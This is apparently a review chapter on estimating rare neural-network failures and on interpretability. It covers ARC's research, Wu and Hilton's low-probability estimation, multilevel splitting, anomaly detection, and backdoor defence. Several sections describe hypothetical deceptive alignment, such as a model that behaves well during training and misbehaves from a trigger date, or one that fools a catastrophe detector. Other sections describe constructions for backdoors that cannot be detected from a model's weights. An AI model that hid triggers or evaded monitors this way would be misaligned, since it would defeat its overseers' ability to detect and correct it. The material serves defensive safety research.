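Circuit researchers can reply that an explanation is useful without a number. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* shares ARC's goal of fully understanding networks, but one of its main reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. It measures progress by whether circuits become simpler and more faithful to the network, which does not require an estimate of accuracy. The investigations of misbehaviour that Lindsey describes are an example of useful explanation without a number, because their purpose is to find what drove one decision, not how often such decisions occur.

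ARC's own work supports the reply. For each of the three trained networks, its researchers used what they had learned to build a more accurate network by hand. They did this for the 432-parameter network even though they had no usable estimate of its accuracy. But a hand-built network shows that they understand one good way to do the task, which is not quite the same as understanding how the trained network does it.

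Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This is compatible with ARC's failure at 432 parameters, because Cammarata asks what each neuron does, while ARC asks how well all of them perform together. Very small networks may also be unusually messy. The hand-built solution needs 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so the trained network may have too few to give each quantity its own neuron. If so, ARC's prerequisite is less compelling than it sounds, since someone could learn to understand large networks without understanding this one.

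But the circuit account, which describes what ARC's five neurons do, gives no reason to expect an error rate of 5% rather than 0.1% or 20%. This hardly matters for accuracy, which can be estimated in seconds by sampling. The gap matters for safety because sampling cannot estimate some quantities, such as the probability of a very rare failure. ARC mainly wants its methods for those quantities, and works on accuracy because it is easy to check.

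## Rare events: estimating what sampling would not see

Methods for estimating the probability of very rare failures are hard to test, because usually nobody knows the true probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this task low probability estimation, and gets around the difficulty by using models small enough to run billions of times. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) presented the work in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* as a possible way to reduce the worst behaviour of AI systems.

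### The test problem

Each model reads a random string of tokens and outputs the token to which it gives the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often this is some chosen target token t:

p = P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

In a talk about the work, Hilton used the output "tree" as the example of a target, a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words and pieces of computer code. The tokens at different positions are independent, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To get reference values, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They chose target tokens whose probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

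The estimation methods were limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, plain sampling almost always returns zero for most targets. A target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear 0.66 times on average, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear 0.00007 times.

### Searching the inputs

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods look for inputs that trigger the target. Both use importance sampling, with a proposal distribution over inputs instead of over a model's answers. The methods can weight each draw correctly because the exact probability of every input is known.

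The first method uses gradients, which measure how the target's logit responds to small changes in the input, to identify which tokens at each position raise that logit, and draws those tokens more often. The second method starts from a random input and repeatedly proposes replacing one token with another, using gradients to favour replacements that raise the logit. It accepts or rejects each replacement by a rule that makes the inputs follow a known distribution in the long run. Unlike the first method, it can favour tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

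Finding one triggering input is not enough to estimate p, the target's probability. Suppose inputs have ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Any particular input then has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so finding one that triggers the target shows only that p is at least 10⁻³⁰. If p is 10⁻⁹, there are about 10²¹ triggering inputs. The ideal proposal, like the balanced one for harmful answers, would make them all more common by the same factor. Hilton contrasts this with an attacker, who needs to find only one kind of triggering input.

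### Recombining the activations

Wu and Hilton's third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need to find a triggering input. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations just before the model computes its logits. It then changes coordinates so that the activations have equal variance in every direction, and splits each activation into a, the component along one direction chosen for the target token, and b, the remainder.

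The method treats the two parts as independent. If so, the a from one input could just as well have come with the b from another, and n samples provide n² combinations. The estimate is

p ≈ (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes t the top token)/n².

With 65,536 samples there are 4.3 billion pairs, as many as the runs used to compute the reference values. For a fixed b, the target wins only when a lies in a certain range, so the program can sort the a's once and look up how many fall in that range instead of checking every pair.

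According to Hilton, the idea came from a failed attempt to fit a normal distribution to the logits. The fit described the bulk of the distribution but not its tails, which were what mattered.

Recombination can also fail, because uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. Take a random point on a circle of radius 1, and let a and b be its horizontal and vertical coordinates. They are uncorrelated, but their sum can never exceed √2 (about 1.41). If the target appears only when a + b is above 1.5, its true probability is 0. Recombining coordinates from different points would give an estimate of about 8.5%, and collecting more samples would only narrow the estimate around that wrong value.

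### The first ranking

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, the two search methods did best. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the recombination method inspired by ARC's ideas, came next, and plain sampling and a fitted normal distribution did worst. In an online exchange, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a contributor to ARC's research called the paper "a negative result about our agenda", though not a conclusive one.

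Quadratic Logit Decomposition is a weak test of ARC's agenda. It assumes that a and b are independent, as a heuristic argument would, but doesn't check the weights for evidence for or against that assumption. It also learns the distributions of a and b by generalising from samples, which ARC doesn't allow in a mechanistic estimate. Hilton acknowledged that it uses only the last layer, and that the methods ARC hopes for would make far more use of earlier layers.

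The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, their penalty was

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is infinite when p̂ is zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose constants they fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. The formula can turn a zero into a sensible small number. Outside a benchmark nobody has those true probabilities, as Parulekar and Liu pointed out when they repeated the test in 2026.

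Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which had wrongly rejected some borderline cases. Both search methods now did much worse than recombination, because for the rarest targets they often found no triggering input and returned zero. Recombination avoided the zeros, but its estimates were generally too high, and the overestimates grew as the targets became rarer.

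### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of multilevel splitting, an older technique for simulating rare events, which they apply to activations. It replaces one tiny probability with a product of moderate ones. Let s be the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target wins when s reaches 0. For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0,

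P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given the level before).

The method estimates one factor at a time:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level so that 40% of them reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the current level. The steps lean towards activations that are typical of the input distribution.
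5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that survived.

If 40% of the activations survive each round, the probability of surviving all 23 rounds is 0.4²³, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 2,000 independent activations per round, each estimate of the surviving share would have a typical relative error of about 2.7%. Over 23 rounds these errors combine to about 13%. Plain sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be that precise.

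The precision of splitting is misleading. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the calculation for the same token, the results typically differed by no more than about 25%. But the errors for different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the inputs, which is a factor of 5 to over 1,000. For recombination, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its estimate for any one token can be far off, and repeating the calculation won't reveal the error.

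Most of that error probably comes from step 4. To decide which activations are typical, the method needs a formula for their distribution. Parulekar and Liu fitted a Student-t distribution to 65,536 samples. It resembles the normal distribution near the middle but has much thicker tails. The probability of a value above 6 is about one in a billion under the standard normal distribution and about one in 1,100 under the Student-t distribution they used. Their formula also treats the coordinates as independent, so splitting relies on the same assumption that distorts recombination.

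To test how much the choice of tail matters, they counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low for 12 tokens, using hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model. Their usual Student-t distribution gave one such estimate, a version with thinner tails gave six, and the normal distribution gave eleven. A version with thicker tails gave none, and neither did one that let several coordinates be extreme together. The choice made little difference for two other input distributions. Since the model and target tokens stayed the same, a tester who picked the wrong tail could underestimate a probability by a factor of 1,000 without any sign of the error.

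The method may also reach activations that no text produces. Text comes in discrete tokens, so a small step from a real activation may lead to an impossible one, which still adds to the estimated probability.

### Which mistakes cost more

Whether splitting or recombination is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu's penalty has an adjustable setting for this. Leaving out the tiny constant that keeps the penalty finite at zero, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m costs

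balanced setting: 2√m + 2/√m − 4, whether too high or too low;
strict setting: ln m + 1/m − 1 if too high, but m − ln m − 1 if too low.

The strict setting is the same as Wu and Hilton's penalty. Suppose one estimator is always 10 times too high, and another is exactly right in nine cases out of ten and 100 times too low in the tenth. On the balanced setting, the second is better, with an average penalty of 1.62 compared with 2.96 for the first. On the strict setting, the first is better, with an average penalty of 1.40 compared with 9.44 for the second.

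The real methods behave in much the same way. These are average penalties over the eight input distributions, and the two settings have different scales:

| Method | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 layers | Balanced, 4 layers | Strict, 1 layer | Strict, 2 layers | Strict, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, changing token probabilities | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
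| Search, swapping tokens | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer recombination, because its errors are mostly on the cautious side. But treating its estimates as upper limits would be a mistake. On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, recombination's strict penalty averaged about 14,600. The strict penalty for overestimates is far too small to produce that average, so some of the estimates must have been drastically low.

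The reference values are least reliable for the rarest targets. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, splitting no longer beat recombination for every model in the balanced setting. But among tokens seen between 50 and 200 times, which are still rare and have errors of at most 14%, splitting did better for all three models. For tokens seen at least 2,000 times, recombination did better for two of the three.

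Splitting also takes a lot of computation. For the two-layer model it took almost seven minutes per token, compared with 1.3 seconds for recombination, and it used over 100 times as many arithmetic operations as the first search method. If that search method used 65,536 runs, the computation needed for splitting would be enough for roughly eight million plain samples. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear about 80 times in those samples, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁶ about eight times, giving typical errors of about 11% and 35%. Plain sampling would therefore be more accurate than splitting for tokens at the more probable end of the range. Splitting could be worth the extra computation at 10⁻⁹, where the token would almost certainly not appear in the plain samples.

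### A tail deduced from the weights

In random networks, the shape of the tail can be worked out from the weights. Wu and colleagues (a different Wu) tested this with cumulant propagation, their method that outperformed sampling at estimating averages. They took random MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The function's average is the probability that the input exceeds 3. This may be a rare event, depending on the neuron's mean and variance.

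Means and variances alone describe a normal distribution, which is a poor guide to the tail. Suppose a neuron's input has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant κ₃, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The first correction to the normal distribution's probability of exceeding a threshold t is

κ₃(t² − 1)φ(t)/6,

where φ is the normal density. If κ₃ is 0.1, the correction raises the probability of exceeding 3 by 44%, from 0.00135 to 0.00194. For a threshold of 5, it triples the probability. A lopsidedness that hardly affects the average can dominate a rare event. And if κ₃ is −0.1, the corrected probability at 5 is negative, which shows that the approximation eventually breaks down.

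Wu and colleagues tracked cumulants up to the third order, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. An event with a probability of about 1 in 5,700 would occur once, on average, in that many runs. For events 100 times rarer, with a probability of around 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs to match that accuracy, or over 1,000 times the computation.

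The advantage lasted until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare for the sampling budget, at a probability of around 2 × 10⁻⁸. Beyond that, no method was clearly better than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues also measured the three cumulants by sampling and applied the same correction. This worked better than assuming a normal distribution, but less well than deriving the cumulants from the weights. Deduction therefore improved the estimate of the tail itself, without needing any input that exceeded the threshold.

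Researchers hope to use deduced estimates of rare events in training. Ordinary training can discourage a disastrous event only if it turns up in a sample, and a rare enough event may never do so. A deduced estimate assigns the event some probability even if it has never occurred, and training could then adjust the weights to lower that probability. This would help only if the estimate stayed accurate as the weights changed.

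### Numbers without examples

Estimating the probability of a failure can be easy even when finding an example is hard, and vice versa. Suppose a program fails whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 60 zeros. If we assume the bits behave like coin flips, we can estimate the failure rate as 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, without running anything. Finding a failing input would take around 10¹⁸ attempts. Hilton uses hash functions to argue that search alone can't be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise proposes methods that don't depend on how the network behaves on concrete inputs.

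Anyone can check an example. If a search finds an input that makes the model output "tree", one run confirms it. Methods that sample whole answers have a similar advantage, because each failure they count is a piece of text that someone can read. Liu and colleagues count only text that the model under test has produced. Angell and colleagues count text from steered versions of the model, then reweight it to match the original model's probabilities. Either method can miss failures. Recombination and splitting, however, may assign a probability to something that never happens, and their output doesn't show whether they have.

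Researchers usually check such a method by testing it on more common events. Parulekar and Liu chose their Student-t distribution this way, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* similarly measures failures in an altered model that fails often and extrapolates to the original. It warns that the relation it uses to extrapolate is empirical and "may break in other settings". Accurate estimates for events with probability near 10⁻⁴ are some evidence that a method will work near 10⁻⁹, but only if the same mechanism produces both kinds of event.

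Forecasts of the riskiest prompt had the same weakness, because a phrase too rare to appear in the test set would not change them. Recombination and splitting both estimate the distribution of activations from 65,536 samples, so they would also miss a mechanism too rare to appear in those samples.

ARC argues that the mechanism behind a rare behaviour is in the weights even when the behaviour never appears in the samples. Hilton imagines a model with three neurons that each check a different detail of a document, and the model misbehaves only if all three are on. An algorithm that could find this structure would detect the danger without needing a document that passes all three checks. It would still have to estimate how often the neurons are on together, but it could look in the earlier layers for a reason they would coincide instead of assuming they are independent. Hilton said in 2025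 that ARC had not shown this to be possible in realistic transformers, because a trained model contains a lot of structure that the algorithm would first have to find.

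## Adversarial inputs, hidden triggers and changed conditions

Even a perfect estimate of a rare failure applies only to the input distribution behind it. Attackers choose inputs because they cause failures, and ordinary users change what they ask for. Let p be the failure probability under the original distribution, and suppose that a new distribution makes no input more than R times as likely as before. Each failing input then adds at most R times as much as it did, so

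new failure probability ≤ R × p.

If p is 10⁻¹² and R is 1,000, the new rate is at most one in a billion, which is reassuring if users' requests drift. But an attacker who types one particular string of 100 bits makes that string 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was among random strings. R is then about 10³⁰ and the upper limit is 10¹⁸, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The trigger may also come from the model's own computation. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes a system that might cooperate when it detects signs of training and stop when they are missing, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour on the training inputs but give no good guarantee about the worst case. Measuring failure rates helps only if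 testers can guess the new conditions and sample from them.

### Published circuits on their worst inputs

Circuit researchers usually report how faithful a circuit is on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the inputs on which three published circuits are least faithful, because an average can hide poor results. The first is the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, the second completes phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

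They kept each circuit intact and replaced activations in the rest of the network with those from a different prompt of the same kind. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is 0 when the two agree exactly. Combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts gave a million pairs for each task.

| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst of a million pairs |
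|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In the worst pair for the names task, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The full model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. But the other four involved a basketball, so this can't be the whole explanation. The size of the divergences needs some caution, because in two of the ten pairs the circuit's top answer was the right name, and the scores listed for those pairs are hard to reconcile with the stated divergences of more than 13.

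These conditions were harsher than those in which researchers had found the circuits, because the replacement prompts could mention a different object and place. When only the names differed, as in the original tests, the average divergence for the names task fell to 0.59, but the worst case was almost 9, about 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst inputs, the full model predicted the right name, while the circuit confidently predicted the giver's name or one from the replacement prompt. These failures are stronger evidence against the circuit because they occurred under the conditions in which it was originally tested. The later-year circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst pairs.

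These are only the worst cases in a random sample, and the names task has just eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about a thousand random inputs are enough to put an upper limit on the divergence for 99% of inputs, with 95% confidence, but an attacker would choose inputs from the other 1%.

A circuit can also fail without an adversary, when the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four standard tasks that differed in these ways. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Across three language models and 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one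 box. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues think the model uses different mechanisms for different examples of what people call one task. The usual search averages over all the examples, so it can merge these mechanisms without affecting the score noticeably. When the researchers mixed the box questions with arithmetic, the search returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic.

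A hidden trigger is a harder case, because its mechanism may not contribute to the model's output on any of the examples. The search would then leave the mechanism out without lowering the circuit's score. The score is unreliable even for mechanisms that the examples do exercise. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, in 13% to 24% of comparisons on four language tasks, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score behaved worse on new examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

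### What a proof about a neighbourhood covers

A proof covers an attacker's input only if that input is in the stated set. For the circuits that Hadad and colleagues certify, the set is every input z within a distance ε of one of the chosen examples, and the guarantee is

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ.

Fewer than half of the circuits found by testing samples had this property: 46.5% on small photographs, 27.6% on traffic signs, 19.2% on handwritten digits and 9.5% on images for guiding a taxiing aircraft. When a verifier had to approve each step of the search, all the circuits had it, and they were at most about a quarter larger on average. The verified search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took under a third of a second.

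The guarantee covers only inputs inside the neighbourhood. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by 3% of its range in either direction. The neighbourhood then contains about 0.06⁷⁸⁴, or 10⁻⁹⁵⁸, of all possible images. Most images outside it look like noise, but a trigger can look like noise too. An image with a small sticker added also falls outside, because the sticker changes a few pixels by much more than 3%. Proving that a circuit matches the network does not prove that the network behaves well, since both may contain the same backdoor. Ruling that out requires a separate proof about the network's output.

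### Training against an estimated catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use heuristic estimates to find dangerous conditions before anyone encounters them. Developers already use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it to behave well on them. But ARC argues that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly enough to detect every potential catastrophe.

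The Alignment Research Center's alternative in *Competing with sampling* starts with a catastrophe detector C, which labels each output of the model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). C might be a group of language models that carefully investigate what M is doing. The developers then adjust an input distribution D to raise

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

while they adjust M's weights to lower it. The adversary therefore proposes whole distributions, not single inputs.

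The earlier example shows why this search needs estimates. A catastrophe requires all three independent conditions, each true once in a million inputs, so its chance is 10⁻¹⁸. If a change to D makes one condition a hundred times as common, the chance rises to 10⁻¹⁶. Sampling would return zero both times, so it could not guide the search. An estimate deduced from the network's structure would reflect the increase, so the search could continue until catastrophes became common enough to study.

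According to ARC, the two main obstacles are that a model smarter than the detector could fool it and that nobody yet knows how to compute the expected value efficiently. Even with a good estimator, adjusting M to lower the estimate could make the estimator miss catastrophes instead of making them rarer. The matching sampling principle does not rule this out, because it limits the estimator's average error over contexts, while this scheme selects unusual ones.

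### Flagging an unfamiliar mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for cases in which the output looks harmless. The idea is to explain why a model behaves well on a trusted set of inputs, then raise an alarm if that explanation does not account for its output on a new input. ARC's Mark Xu, in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, compares this to a factory that rejects any product with unusual measurements. The method inspects the model's reasoning, so it might work even if the model has tampered with every sensor that would reveal harm.

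Suppose a model checks the date and will misbehave from day 50, but training covers only the first 40 days. Any full explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always comes out true. On day 50 the check comes out false and the explanation no longer applies, so a monitor that tests whether the explanation still holds can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the model was about to do.

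The same rule would also flag a harmless model the first time it saw a new year. Xu thinks this is manageable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a million trusted inputs never involved some mechanism, it should appear in only about one new input in a million, so flagging it each time would be tolerable. Outside that distribution, whether to flag an input depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Xu would not want an alarm when a model adds larger numbers than before by the same method. Filan replies that a military adviser facing its first coup may have to reason in new ways, and that a description of its mechanism broad enough to permit this might also permit "wait until you can take over". Xu calls the objection "extremely valid".

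Experiments so far have tested a simpler version. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the cases with names from Bob's group among harder questions with new names.

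The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random Bob-like case as more unusual than a random Alice-like one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama, the average over detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks, and the best detector was perfect on every one. On the other five tasks, the averages were between 0.42 and 0.53. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule for three of these. It had learned the rule for city populations and sentiment, but the averages for those two were still only 0.49 and 0.53. Mistral's average for city populations was 0.91, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the task. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

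In an earlier version of the test, part of the detectors' success probably came from a shortcut. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could flag any prompt without it. Adding more names made most tasks harder.

These results count only weakly against ARC's proposal, because none of the detectors contained an explanation of the model's behaviour. Most measured how far a model's activations were from their usual range. Others estimated how much each attention head affected the answer, which is closer to ARC's idea. These did worse overall, although they sometimes beat chance where the activations were uninformative. ARC's version needs an explanation, which ARC could not produce even for the network with 432 parameters.

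Detecting rare triggers also requires a far lower rate of false alarms. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a detector that catches every trigger but wrongly flags 1% of other inputs raises about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

### A puzzle network with one right answer

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* shows what a person can learn by reading a network with a hidden trigger. The trading firm built the network by hand, published all its weights and challenged readers to work out what it did. The network outputs 0 for almost any text, so random tests would suggest that it always does.

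A university student named Alex started with the last two layers, which hold three copies of a 16-byte value v and compare it with a fixed value x. For each byte, they compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers, this sum is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. If v is one more than x, for example, the sum is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. The last layer adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if every byte matches. Alex soon knew exactly when the network would output a nonzero value, which no feasible number of random tests would have revealed.

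Finding an input that met the condition was much harder. Alex turned the network into a set of equations, merged redundant neurons to cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, and ran a solver that never finished. A different kind of solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables and then made no further progress. Alex eventually noticed that the pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function such as SHA-256. Alex then compared the network's activations with several standard hashes and identified the function as MD5.

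This identification was incomplete. The network produced the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters because of a mistake its designers had not noticed. Alex traced the mistake through the layers in two days, but finding it did not help reverse the hash. Alex found the answer by guessing pairs of lowercase English words, which hints in the puzzle had suggested. The first list, of 10,000 words, did not contain the answer, but a longer one did.

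Alex therefore learned the condition and the target from the weights, but not the input. Knowing the condition and target also makes it possible to estimate the probability that a text matches. If MD5 behaves like a random function, a random text matches all 16 bytes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But if the text consists of two words drawn from a list of 100,000 that contains the answer, the probability is about one in ten billion. The network and its trigger are the same in both cases, and only the input distribution differs. The hints gave Alex a better distribution, and an attacker may have similar information.

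### Backdoors hidden from anyone who reads the weights

Jane Street left the equality test where a solver could find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor more effectively. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but anyone with the company's secret key can get any loan approved by changing tiny details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

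One backdoor construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates when small details of the input encode a valid signature. If nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only run the model cannot efficiently find any input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the signature check.

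Another construction, for random Fourier features, hides the backdoor even from a tester who can inspect the weights. Random Fourier features is a method that computes waves along randomly chosen directions and trains only the weights that combine them. The company runs the standard algorithm on the real data but draws the directions from a distribution with a secret pattern. To distinguish them from properly random directions, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

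This limit applies to every efficient method of inspecting the finished model, whether it uses circuits or heuristic arguments. It also affects proofs. Every input to the backdoored classifier has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer, so a sound verifier can never prove the classifier robust. If such a verifier were efficient and often succeeded on honest classifiers from the same training method, it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. An efficient verifier must therefore almost always fail on the honest classifiers too, even if they are robust.

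The theorem about weights covers simple networks and a deliberate attacker, and it does not show that ordinary training creates such backdoors. The bank could defend itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them, though this would take much more computation. It could also add noise to each application, which helps only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

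### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

ARC responds by giving the defender an easier task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. In the Jane Street puzzle, for example, finding the two words was hard, but a monitor on the last two layers would detect them immediately.

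The paper defines the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an honest function f from some class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

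Defence is possible only if the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose their own, nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one.

With unlimited computation, the best defender's chance of error is proportional to dε, up to the 50% expected from guessing. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a new function from a random sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

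In general this takes exponential time. A fast version exists whenever the class of functions can be learned quickly. But for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can scramble the program so that a defender who sees the trigger input still cannot tell that the input is special. Seeing the input therefore helps the defender in some cases but not in all.

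Their most encouraging example is the decision tree, which checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. The chance of reaching a leaf after 30 or more checks is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose also that an altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. On the trigger, the two trees must make at least 60 checks between them, because they also disagree on every other input that gives the same results on those checks. The original almost certainly makes fewer than 30, so the altered tree must make more than 30, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting them.

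This defence is mechanistic because it uses the way the tree reaches its answer and never runs the tree on another input. It is also a simple form of anomaly detection, but it is difficult to extend to other functions. One might check each gate of a logic formula for an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With 100 input bits, its trigger has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, yet on that input every gate receives a combination that occurs in at least an eighth of random cases. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the trigger, so a defender may need to reorganise a network's computation before looking for anomalies.

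The game is also an imperfect model of deceptive alignment, where the trigger comes from training rather than a random draw. Christiano and colleagues are wary of defences that learn a new function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They expect mechanistic defences to carry over better to deceptive alignment, but have few examples of them.

Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can record the whole training process. In the proof about scrambled programs, the attacker builds the honest function from a secret key. A defender with that key could calculate the right answer for any input and immediately spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training record might similarly expose a trigger that is too well hidden to find in the weights.

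## Whether every behaviour has an explanation that can be found

A training record can expose a hidden trigger only if the trigger has an explanation and someone can extract that explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano treats these as two separate bets by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is less likely than not.

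Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months of August 2026. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

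### A reason for every coincidence

Christiano cites the record of mathematics and physics as evidence that explanations exist. For example, someone might simulate billiard balls and find more of them on one side of the table when they expected an even spread, or find that a search algorithm solves 99% of random logic puzzles when it should solve 1%. In essentially every such case, people have eventually explained the surprise, and their calculations then roughly agreed with the experiment.

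The belief behind this is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Timothy Gowers applied the principle to the digits of π. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than primes that leave 1. When ARC discussed this in 2025, mathematicians had a good heuristic explanation for it but could prove it only under unproven assumptions.

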